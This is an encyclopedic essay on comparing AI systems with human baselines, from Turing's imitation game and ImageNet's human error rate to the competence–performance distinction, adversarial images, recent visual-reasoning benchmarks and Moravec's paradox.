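# Human cognitive capacities as benchmarks for artificial intelligence

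## What it means to measure a machine against a person

Researchers and companies commonly judge artificial intelligence (AI) by giving a machine and a group of people the same task and comparing the results. The people's measured performance is called the human baseline. A machine that equals it is "human-level" on that test, but what this means depends on the task, the people and the conditions under which they worked. Engineers use such comparisons to track progress, and psychologists use them to study whether machines work the way minds do. The comparisons also matter in arguments about the risks of AI, many of which depend on when machines will match people and at which tasks.

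### From the imitation game to AGI

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator and answer questions by teleprinter. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. The human baseline is therefore the rate at which a man succeeds at the same deception. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

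Turing saw that the imitation game might be unfair to machines, because a machine could think in a different way from a person and fail for that reason. A man who tried to pass for a machine would likewise fail at once, because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate. In one of Turing's specimen exchanges, the player is asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. That is 100 too low, and a mistake like this helps a machine look human. Turing called the objection very strong, but replied that nobody need worry about it if a machine can play the game well anyway. This reply covers only machines that succeed. A machine that loses might still think, and the game would not show it.

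Each later standard lost much of its importance once a machine met it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, from November 2025, traces this pattern. Chess served as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered much less in discussions of intelligence. In 2015 a vision model exceeded estimated human performance at classifying objects, and over the next two years AlphaGo defeated the best players of Go, a more complex game than chess. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the result barely made the news. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's explanation is that people redefine "real intelligence" so that it still sets them apart from machines.

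A more charitable reading, which seems at least half right, is that critics can reasonably drop a test when a machine's success shows that it measured less than everyone supposed. Chess impressed people because a person who plays it brilliantly can usually do a great many other things too, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Hofstadter's complaint still has force because critics tend to discover that a standard was too low only after a machine has met it, and they seldom say beforehand what result would change their minds. The evidence can then settle little, as in the 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

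The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) owes some of its appeal to the failure of single tests. Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can work with general knowledge wherever a human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, later a founder of Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. The term was meant to convey breadth, but its users have never agreed on which people a machine should be compared with. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Expert surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which one common definition, given in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), ties to the performance of a typical human in most professions. The Levels of AGI, a scheme Google DeepMind published in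 2023, has a lower starting point. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), its first level requires a system to equal or somewhat exceed an unskilled human. The choice of definition can also affect contractual rights. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an expert panel has to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights depend on the panel's decision.

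Some theorists reject the human standard altogether. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is not a defined point of comparison, since people differ in culture, schooling and access to tools. It also argues that people are not general problem-solvers in any formal sense, since they fail at large sums that are trivial for a machine. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) attributes the habit of equating human with general intelligence partly to self-flattery. These objections seriously weaken the unqualified phrase "human-level intelligence", but they apply much less to a claim such as "this system scored higher than the median of 500 adults on this test", which does not depend on whether human intelligence is general.

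### Automatic and deliberate thought

People find chess and long division hard but recognise a friend's face easily. Psychologists call mental work automatic when it is fast, takes little effort and runs without deliberate control. Deliberate processing is slow and effortful, and a person can direct it and partly report on it. Dual-process theories hold that this difference reflects two distinct types of thinking. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the labels "System 1" and "System 2" for them.

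*Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* repeats Kahneman's illustration of System 1, in which the words "banana" and "vomit" appear side by side. A reader involuntarily responds with unpleasant images, mild surprise and probably a rough story in which the bananas caused the vomiting, but notices only the result of this process. Kahneman illustrates System 2 with tasks such as counting backwards, which people only do deliberately. Textbook descriptions give each system a long list of features. *Intuition and Insight*, for example, describes System 1 as non-conscious, fast, associative, holistic, automatic and emotional, and System 2 as conscious, slow, analytic, serial, controlled and free of emotion.

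The main doubt about the theory is that the features on those lists do not always occur together. An experienced driver changes gear quickly and with little effort, yet may be aware of doing it. As *Dual Process Theory* points out, even six pairs of opposites allow 64 combinations. A strict two-system theory permits only two of these, all six features from one list or all six from the other, so it has to explain why the other 62 never occur. *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, a review from 2026, reports evidence that speed, automaticity, low effort and lack of awareness can occur separately. Critics call this the "alignment problem", which is unrelated to AI alignment. They add that labelling a process "Type 1" explains nothing unless someone can specify the mechanism independently.

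Careful defenders of dual-process theory now make a narrower claim. In the version that *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) discusses, Type 1 processes run autonomously and do not need working memory, the small store in which a person holds information while using it. Type 2 processes do need it. Speed and emotion are not part of this definition. Neither is error, because a sound logical judgement can also come to mind automatically. The popular picture of a fast System 1 whose mistakes are corrected by a careful System 2 therefore goes beyond the theory. "Automatic" and "deliberate" are still useful descriptions of how a person performs a task, but they do not establish that the brain contains two systems, or give any reason to expect that tasks people do automatically will be easy for a machine.

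"Pre-conscious" is a narrower term for a process that occurs in the brain before the person is aware of it. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) observe in *Just aware enough* that people often register changes around them and adjust their actions before paying conscious attention, and sometimes without ever doing so. Much automatic processing is pre-conscious in this sense, but the two ideas differ, because someone can watch an automatic process at work, as the driver does with the gears. The timing alone also doesn't show whether brain activity that comes before awareness has already settled what the person will do.

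### Competence and performance

A test result records what a system did on one occasion, which may differ from what it is able to do. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have called the underlying capacity "competence" and its expression on a given occasion "performance". An English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". A listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses has run out of working memory but still knows the grammar.

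In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argued that people who test machines should adopt the distinction between performance and competence, drawing on models from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as though they had no idea that things fall. Yet they stare measurably longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. On this account, babies know more than their clumsy handling of objects shows. The same method can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be the only obstacle, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human household and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. Because his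 vocal tract could not explain this failure, it became much safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone's best machine example concerns image classifiers, which are networks trained to label pictures. Some of them confidently label certain patches of visual noise "crossword puzzle". A person would describe the same patch as stripes on a swirling background, and researchers took the error as a sign that the machines see very differently from people. But such a network can only output a label from its training set, so it can't indicate that a picture only looks a little like a crossword puzzle. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone imposed the same restriction on people by showing them the noise images and offering only the network's label and one or more others drawn at random. People chose the network's label more often than chance would predict, so at least some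 of the apparent difference came from the restricted choice of answers. The result doesn't show that the networks see as people do, because beating chance on a short list is easy.

Firestone proposes three rules for a fair comparison. One is to restrict people in the way that machines are restricted. Another is to give machines human limits. Engineers can make a classifier call a cat a dog by altering the picture too slightly for anyone to notice. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues required the alteration to work on networks that viewed the picture through a model of the human retina. The altered cat had visibly doglike features, and people who saw it only briefly also called it a dog. The third rule is to fit the task to each participant. People can recognise an object from a small crop of a photograph, but they abruptly fail when the crop shrinks past a critical size, whereas networks seemed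 to decline gradually. The crops, however, came from experiments on people. When Christina Funke and colleagues let networks select their own crops, the networks showed the same sudden drop. Researchers easily miss such mismatches because they know the human way of doing a task from their own experience. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that using humans as the reference point can distort how researchers interpret their results.

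Some differences remained after all three precautions. Nine classifiers of the late 2010s performed at or near chance at judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network did no better than chance after a million. These results are good evidence about those networks, but not about the very different models that followed.

A machine's success on a test can mislead as badly as its failure. One classifier detected pneumonia well in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Researchers call such a strategy a shortcut. The classifier lacked the competence that a doctor would have inferred from its performance,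 and only scans from other hospitals revealed this.

Tests can also underrate or overrate language models. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a base model, one without the later training that teaches it to follow instructions, may be unable to reply in the format a test requires and yet assign the highest probability to the correct continuation. They also cite a study in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51 per cent of cases when the hidden sentence was likely and in 13 per cent when it was unlikely, so testing it only on likely sentences would have overrated it. Newer reasoning models do far better, although the likelihood of the answer still affects them. It affects people too, which is why proofreaders miss typing errors in predictable sentences.

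### Two opposite errors

Anthropomorphism is the error of reading human traits into a machine on too little evidence. People do this largely automatically, and technical expertise does little to prevent it. For example, a chatbot's fluent apology suggests regret to an engineer much as it does to anyone else.

The opposite of anthropomorphism has several names. The primatologist Frans de Waal called it "anthropodenial" in the study of animals, and the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use "anthropocentric bias" for the machine case. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that the latter term covers two mistakes: dismissing a capacity because the machine does not exercise it in a recognisably human way, and holding the machine to a standard that people would fail. The first mistake can arise with Brain-Score, which rates networks by how closely their behaviour and internal activity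 match human data. Firestone remarks that a small child would almost certainly get a low behavioural score on it, despite having a human brain. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2019) concentrates on the second mistake, which he calls "anthropofabulation". He argues that critics of AI have examined machine performance very sceptically but have hardly examined the human performance they compare it with. They picture a skilled person on a good day, when the relevant comparison may be an average person who is tired and has misread the question.

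Correcting for one of these errors can lead to the other. An evaluator who blames every failure on a performance constraint will never conclude that a machine lacks an ability, while attributing every success to a shortcut rules out ever crediting it with one. Firestone's approach avoids this problem by removing each supposed constraint and repeating the test to see whether the machine still fails.

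### What to ask of any comparison

A test may not measure the capacity it is meant to measure. The X-ray classifier scored well at detecting pneumonia but relied on a different skill. A test can also hide an ability the system has by making side demands, such as an awkward answer format; *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2026) cites work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank that found this in language models. Meertens and colleagues object that talk of "human-level" performance assumes a single scale. A system may be far better than people at one ability and far worse at another.

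A human baseline depends on which people are tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That choice is defensible, but specialists would set a higher bar on most technical tasks, and a sample that included people with less schooling would probably set a lower one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to describe how they recruited the human participants, what those participants scored and how uncertain that figure is.

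Burnell and colleagues want people and models to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools. But people often get practice trials that models do not, while models may have been trained on the test questions. Some differences cannot be removed this way. Cowley and colleagues (2022) point out in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that an algorithm does not tire over thousands of trials. A human driver looking for pedestrians also cannot set aside everything else she knows about how pedestrians behave.

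A score supports a claim about performance on a particular test under particular conditions. Concluding that a machine works as a mind does, is safe to use, or will soon do everything people do requires further premises, and people usually disagree about those premises. Burnell and colleagues accept this limit for their own scheme, saying that anyone who plans to use a system for a particular job still has to test it on that job.

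## Recognising objects at a glance

Vision is the most familiar case of automatic processing. A person who walks into a strange kitchen sees a table, a kettle and a cat at once, without effort or any idea how they do it. Because seeing is so easy for people, early AI researchers expected it to be fairly easy to build. In 1966 Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a summer project in which students would construct a significant part of a visual system, with naming objects as the final goal. Machines could not reliably name the objects in ordinary photographs until nearly fifty years later.

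### The first 150 milliseconds

Psychologists have measured the speed of vision since the late 1960s by showing people pictures in rapid succession. *Rapid visual categorization is not guided by early salience-based selection* describes some of this early work. Mary Potter and Ellen Levy showed people sequences of 16 magazine photographs at up to eight a second, then tested what they remembered. Potter and Barbara Faulconer later showed simple line drawings between masks, jumbles of lines that interrupt processing of the preceding image. People needed to see a drawing for about 44 milliseconds to reach 50 per cent accuracy.

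Such experiments measure how long a picture must stay visible, not how long the brain works on it. Reaction times don't isolate the brain's visual processing either, because they include the time needed to decide and to move. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996), Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot therefore also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Participants saw an unfamiliar photograph for 20 milliseconds and had to respond only if it contained an animal. They were right 94 per cent of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds. But the scalp recordings for animal and non-animal pictures diverged at roughly 150 milliseconds, and the researchers concluded that the necessary visual processing takes less time than that.

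For a brain, 150 milliseconds is very fast, because a signal has to pass through many stages between the retina and the areas at the side of the brain that respond to whole objects, and each stage takes time. Thorpe and his colleagues argued that this leaves time for little more than a single forward pass, with hardly any for later stages to send corrections back. The image classifiers of the 2010s had a similar one-way design, which made it attractive to compare them with the brain.

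Later experiments measured the timing more precisely. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* reports that correct hand responses start to outnumber errors at about 260 milliseconds, for vehicles as well as animals. When people only had to move their eyes towards the picture with the animal, correct responses started to outnumber errors at 120 milliseconds. Practice did not help. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found that they categorised new scenes just as quickly as familiar ones. Rhesus macaques can also do a version of the task, so the ability isn't specifically human.

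The figure of 150 milliseconds needs careful interpretation. The original experiment showed each picture for only 20 milliseconds, but no mask followed, so the brain could keep processing the picture after it vanished. Researchers also dispute what the early signal means. Photographs of animals differ from other photographs in colour and outline, and averaging hundreds of trials could pick up those differences without any recognition. Rufin VanRullen, who discusses this problem in *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, had people look for animals in one block of trials and vehicles in the next, so that the same pictures served as both targets and distractors. Differences due to the pictures themselves appeared earlier, but a difference that depended on the viewer's task still began at about 150 milliseconds.

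Jeffrey Johnson and Bruno Olshausen were less convinced. *Differential Visual Processing of Animal Images, with and without Conscious Awareness* recounts that they found only a later signal was related to how well people did, and attributed the earlier one to early visual processing. The paper also reports a difference between animal and non-animal pictures even when people did not consciously see them, although the signals were much weaker, so some of this sorting seems to be pre-conscious. The safest reading is that the brain has some information about a picture's category by about 150 milliseconds. However, "animal or not" is a coarse question, and answering it requires far less than understanding a scene.

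### Where ImageNet's 5 per cent came from

The best-known comparison between human and machine vision used a much finer set of categories and no time limit. From 2010 a laboratory at Stanford ran an annual contest in which programs sorted pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into 1,000 categories, many of them breeds of dog. A program could make five guesses for each picture and failed only if all five were wrong. GoogLeNet, Google's winning network in 2014, failed on 6.7 per cent of the test pictures.

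Nobody knew how well a person would do until Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student in the Stanford laboratory, tested it. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014) describes how he built an interface that showed 13 example pictures for each category, because no one can remember all 1,000 categories. He first tried paid workers and then colleagues, but they made too many errors, so he decided that the only way to get close to GoogLeNet was to go through the long training himself. After practising, he labelled 1,500 test pictures at roughly one a minute. He got 5.1 per cent wrong, against 6.8 per cent for GoogLeNet on the same pictures.

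AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* quotes a passage in which the organisers describe their human labellers as expert annotators who practised on a few hundred images before moving to the test set. There were two labellers, and the second practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 and got 12 per cent wrong, a higher error rate than GoogLeNet's. The page for Karpathy's interface credits "our best annotators" with an error rate of 5.1 per cent, but this widely cited figure comes from a single annotator.

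The human annotator and GoogLeNet tended to make different mistakes. About 37 per cent of his errors came from confusing very similar categories, mostly dog breeds, compared with about 7 per cent of GoogLeNet's. In about another 24 per cent, he hadn't realised that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet had trouble with small or thin objects, colour-filtered photographs, and drawings or statues of objects. Both struggled when a picture contained many objects and it was unclear which one the label referred to. A good part of the human error rate therefore reflected gaps in his knowledge of dog breeds and of the category list, rather than in his ability to recognise objects by sight.

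In February 2015 a team at Microsoft Research reported an error rate of 4.94 per cent and described it as the first result to surpass human-level performance on the task. Within days, a Google team reported 4.8 per cent and wrote that this exceeded "the accuracy of human raters". The Microsoft team added that its result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, but later accounts rarely mentioned this qualification.

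The announcement was premature even on its own terms. The gap between 5.1 and 4.94 per cent amounts to two or three pictures in 1,500. Karpathy's score has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, so the two results were indistinguishable. Five years later, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues published a more careful baseline in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). They trained five people and first corrected the answer key, so that a picture with several objects could have several right answers. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five, and on the 590 categories of inanimate objects the people were still about 4 percentage points ahead.

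### Noise and elephant skin

Karpathy's comparison used clean photographs like those the networks had trained on. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and three leading networks on distorted pictures as well. They showed people pictures from 16 everyday categories for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a mask, and gave the networks the same pictures. They used twelve kinds of distortion, such as lower contrast or added noise. The networks did about as well as people on clean colour pictures, but their accuracy fell much faster than people's as most of the distortions grew stronger.

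Training networks on one distortion taught them to handle that distortion but hardly any other. A network trained on pictures with one kind of random speckle could do better than people on that speckle, yet fail on a different speckle that looks almost the same to a human eye. People seem to recognise objects in fog, at dusk and through a dirty windscreen without separate training for each. The networks had learned something narrower that happened to work on clean photographs, which seriously limits what the ImageNet score had shown.

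"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" (Geirhos et al., 2019) suggested that image-recognition networks rely more on texture than people do. The team showed people and networks pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it about 22 per cent of the time. Texture is usually enough to identify the object in an ImageNet photograph, so training did not force the network to learn shapes.

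The same paper showed that training could reduce such networks' reliance on texture. The team repainted the training pictures in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape about 81 per cent of the time and coped better with many distortions it had never seen. By 2021, Geirhos and colleagues reported that the best models, some of which had learned from hundreds of millions of images, outperformed people who saw the pictures only briefly on most of their sets of distorted images. The models still made their mistakes on different pictures from people. The texture results held for the networks of 2018, but anyone who cites them against machine vision today is citing a gap that has mostly closed.

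### Pictures made to deceive

Adversarial images looked like even stronger evidence that networks do not recognise objects as people do. An attacker with a copy of a network can calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the score of a wrong label. Shifting every pixel a tiny amount in the direction that raises that score then changes the network's answer. In the standard example, from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda. The network had labelled the original "panda" with 58 per cent confidence, but it labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99 per cent confidence.

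Two experiments from the previous section complicate this. Zhou and Firestone found that people could often guess which label a network had given to a patch of noise, and Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures in ways that swayed people as well as networks. The second result depended on showing each picture for less than a tenth of a second before a mask replaced it, which leaves the brain little time for anything beyond the first forward pass. One attractive interpretation is that this first pass makes some of the same mistakes as a classifier, but people usually have time to process the picture further.

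That can't be the whole explanation. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, showed people two altered versions of one photograph, with no time limit. Neither version looked like a cat, but the researchers had altered one to make a neural network more likely to label it a cat. Asked which was more cat-like, people picked that one more often than chance would predict, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a 256-level scale. Human and machine vision evidently share some sensitivity to these patterns, but the effect on people was much weaker. They leaned slightly towards one picture when forced to choose, whereas the network in the panda example labelled its image a gibbon with almost complete confidence.

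Human vision also fails on pictures designed to fool it. In Edward Adelson's checkerboard illusion, a square in shadow looks much lighter than a square in the light, although both are the same grey. The illusion persists even after the viewer has measured the two squares. People can see despite such failures, so a machine's failure on a contrived picture doesn't by itself show that the machine can't. Illusions are often side effects of something useful. The brain allows for the shadow because this helps it judge the colour of real tiles. A network's reliance on faint patterns is likewise useful on ordinary photographs, where those patterns are associated with the right label.

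Human illusions are rare and hard to invent, whereas an attacker can turn almost any photograph into an adversarial image. Part of this difference arises because an attacker can calculate exactly how a network will respond to each pixel. No one can do this for a brain, so the search for human illusions has been far less thorough. That probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because the effect on people was small even when researchers used a network to do the searching. Adversarial images do show that a classifier can be accurate on average and still be unsafe to use where someone has a reason to deceive it.

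### Counting crossings and tracing lines

By 2024 the leading systems were multimodal models, language models that also take images. They could describe a photograph in detail, and testers began to ask whether they could handle much simpler pictures. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) built seven tasks out of lines, circles and squares. In one, a model had to say how many times two coloured lines crossed, with zero, one and two as the possible answers. In another, it had to count the coloured routes between two stations on a toy subway map.

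The four commercial models averaged 58 per cent across the tasks, compared with 24 per cent for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 78 per cent overall, 75 per cent on the line crossings and 58 per cent on the subway map. The models did much better when the shapes were further apart. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues give an "expected" human accuracy of 100 per cent, which they assumed and did not measure. That figure is probably about right for two crossing lines and a little too high for nine overlapping pentagons.

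Their most interesting result concerns the distinction between competence and performance. A multimodal model has a part that encodes the image and a language model that turns the encoding into an answer. The team trained a very simple classifier directly on the encodings from two small open models, and it could tell whether circles touched or how often lines crossed with more than 99 per cent accuracy. The encodings therefore contained the information, but the language models failed to express it in their answers. It is unknown whether the same was true of the large commercial models.

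Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 388 puzzles that need little language for *BabyVision*, starting from children's textbooks and tests of visual development. Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, scored 94.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, the highest-scoring model in January 2026, scored 49.7 per cent, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4. Models did especially badly at counting the blocks in a drawing of a three-dimensional stack. None exceeded 21 per cent, while the adults answered every question correctly. On mazes, the adults scored 95 per cent and Gemini scored 30. Models that had to follow a winding line often switched to another line where the two crossed.

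The comparison with children drew the most attention. Chen and colleagues tested 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, on a subset of 20 puzzles. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The paper's summary therefore overstates the results when it says that models fail at things even three-year-olds do "effortlessly". The children also had a 45-minute lesson to complete the 20 puzzles, or more than two minutes for each. Some of the tasks are hard even for adults, who scored only 78 per cent when matching a cube to its unfolded net. BabyVision measures basic visual skill, but much of it requires deliberate work with a picture, unlike spotting an animal in 20 milliseconds.

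Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck". They think the models turn a picture into something like a description and reason about that, losing whatever is hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of a line. This fits the 2024 finding about encodings and an experiment in which the team trained a small model on 1,400 similar puzzles. The model's overall score rose from 13.1 to 17.9 per cent, but it got slightly worse at tracking lines and paths. But letting a model draw its answer did not help much. The best image generator they tried solved 18 per cent of an adapted set and none of the mazes.

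The scores then rose very quickly. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, which carries the Chinese developer Moonshot's July 2026 description of its model, lists BabyVision scores of 90.5 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 88.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These models could write and run Python code to enlarge part of a picture or follow a line pixel by pixel, so their scores are not directly comparable with January's 49.7. The scores are still reasonable evidence of what a system can do, since people may follow a maze with a finger, but they are weaker evidence of whether the model can see the line without running code.

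*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a harder test, inspired in part by the 150-millisecond finding. It covers things that a picture or video implies without showing, such as whether a car can fit between two parked ones or why a man stopped running after a bus. Twenty people scored 93.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6. Gemini 4 Argon is now slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Scale Labs' leaderboard with 55.4, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Four models have taken both this test and the earlier one, and their scores on the two differ greatly.

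| | BabyVision (models with Python) | Humanity's Sixth Sense (no tools) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1 | 93.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9 | 30.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 25.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2 | 23.5 |

Tools account for some of the contrast but probably not most of it, because Guo and colleagues found only a modest improvement when they let models manipulate the images. More thinking time also helped little. Guo and colleagues sorted more than 8,500 wrong answers by cause and found that 53 per cent came from misperceiving something visible, such as a size or the direction someone was facing. Another 41 per cent came from a wrong inference about something out of sight, and only 5 per cent came from faulty logic. Questions about people's intentions and relationships were the hardest for most models.

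The human score of 93 per cent somewhat overstates how often people are right about scenes in general. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and the team kept only the 522 on which the reviewers agreed unanimously about the answer. People are almost certain to score highly on a test made only of questions on which people agree, though this doesn't explain a gap of nearly 40 points. The participants also didn't have to answer at a glance, although the paper's introduction mentions fractions of a second.

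Results on judgements of depth and layout are mixed. BLINK, a 2024 set of classic vision problems, includes the question of which of two marked points is nearer the camera. People averaged 95.7 per cent on the whole set, and GPT-4V, the strongest model at the time, got about 51 per cent. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests a more laborious task, drawing an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of its rooms. On a scale where random plans score 0 and perfect ones 1, Gemini 4 Carbon ties with the human baseline at 0.586. People are evidently not very good at this task, even though they easily find their way around actual apartments.

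### Whether everyday vision was underrated

Early AI researchers greatly underestimated how hard it would be to engineer object recognition. The usual example is Seymour Papert's 1966 Summer Vision Project at MIT, which aimed to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. It is also an early case of what became known as Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines. People recognise objects without effort and had no sense of how much work their brains were doing, so they assumed the task was simple.

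People repeated the mistake in a subtler form with ImageNet, when they treated naming the main object in a photograph as equivalent to seeing. After a network matched one trained annotator at this task, many people concluded that machines had surpassed human vision. But a person who glances at a street also sees which way the cyclist is facing, whether the van will fit and who is about to step off the kerb, and a driver has to act on all of this within a second or so. The tests of 2026 measure some of these abilities for the first time, and the best models answer little more than half the questions correctly.

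The newest benchmarks make it easy to overrate human vision too, because they test educated adults on carefully selected questions with generous time limits. People are mediocre at cube nets and floor plans, and most could not tell a Norwich terrier from a Norfolk. The size of a gap between people and models is also a poor guide to how long it will last. On BabyVision, models with a Python interpreter came within 4 points of the adults six months after the January 2026 scores could have made line tracing seem beyond this kind of model.

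## Human time as a measure of difficulty

People can spot an animal in a photograph within a fraction of a second, and two well-known claims disagree about what such speed implies for machines. In 2016 Andrew Ng, then head of AI research at Baidu, proposed that machines could soon do whatever takes a person less than a second of thought. The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued in 1988 that the skills people use without effort are the hardest to build into machines. Researchers later extended the grading of tasks by human time from one second to hours and months, and it became one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress.

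### The one-second rule

Ng was writing for managers who wanted to know what AI could do for their businesses. Most of the useful systems of the time learned to turn an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label. In the article (Harvard Business School Publishing, 2016), Ng estimates that a program for tagging photographs needs tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recogniser needs tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts. His rule of thumb is that AI can probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second, now or in the near future. His examples include checking security video for suspicious behaviour and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

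The rule has a plausible rationale, because a person has little time for a chain of reasoning in one second, and the networks of 2016 could not carry out such chains. In his later teaching, Ng added that the concept has to be simple, that there has to be a lot of data, and that the system will probably do badly on kinds of data it has not seen, as the X-ray classifier did at new hospitals.

Without those conditions, Ng's rule is too broad, since the best models still often misjudge everyday scenes that people take in quickly. The rule is also hard to refute because "the near future" has no date. It applies only to quick tasks, so it does not imply that work requiring hours of thought is safe from automation. A reader in 2016 might have drawn that inference, which turned out to be wrong.

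### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement was difficult or impossible. In 1979, his own Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a camera, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, because animals that did them badly were less likely to survive. The brain therefore has a lot of highly refined machinery for these tasks, which works without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it slowly, using machinery that evolved for other purposes. On this account, the effort a person feels reflects how poorly the brain is suited to a task,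 and is a poor guide to how much computation the task needs. An engineer starting from nothing has to supply all of that computation, which Moravec also tried to estimate.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote in 1986 that "we're least aware of what our minds do best." This applies to learned skills as well as inherited ones. In 2008, Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson asked golfers to putt, spend a few minutes describing how they did it, and then putt again. Skilled golfers who had described their technique needed about twice as many putts to reach the same target as skilled golfers who had spent the time on something unrelated. They could putt well, but they evidently couldn't put into words how they did it.

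Early AI researchers wrote programs by hand, so they could include only the knowledge they could state. This worked much better for logic and planning than for vision. Machine learning removes much of this obstacle, because a network that learns from labelled photographs doesn't need anyone to explain how they recognise a cat. The limits of self-observation are therefore more useful for explaining why researchers neglected some abilities in the past than for predicting which abilities will be difficult for AI in the future, at least where examples are plentiful.

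Machines could name the objects in a photograph before they could write competent essays, which is another problem for the evolutionary account. Vision is much older than language, so that account predicts the opposite order. A better predictor of when machines can do a task, at least for the past fifteen years, is whether engineers had enough examples and computing power to train a network on it.

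### Which tasks are on the list

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that Moravec's paradox rests on a selective list of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as telling whether a room is dark, and many are hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. Discussions of the paradox leave these out because nobody finds them interesting. The remaining tasks are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, so an inverse relationship between human and machine difficulty is guaranteed.

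This objection refutes the paradox as a general law. Nobody has drawn a representative sample of human tasks and found that the easy ones are harder for machines. Where researchers have collected a large set of tasks in a single field, as METR did for software, the tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI systems too. But the objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that machines' physical skills have lagged behind their intellectual ones, since that claim depends on what robots can do.

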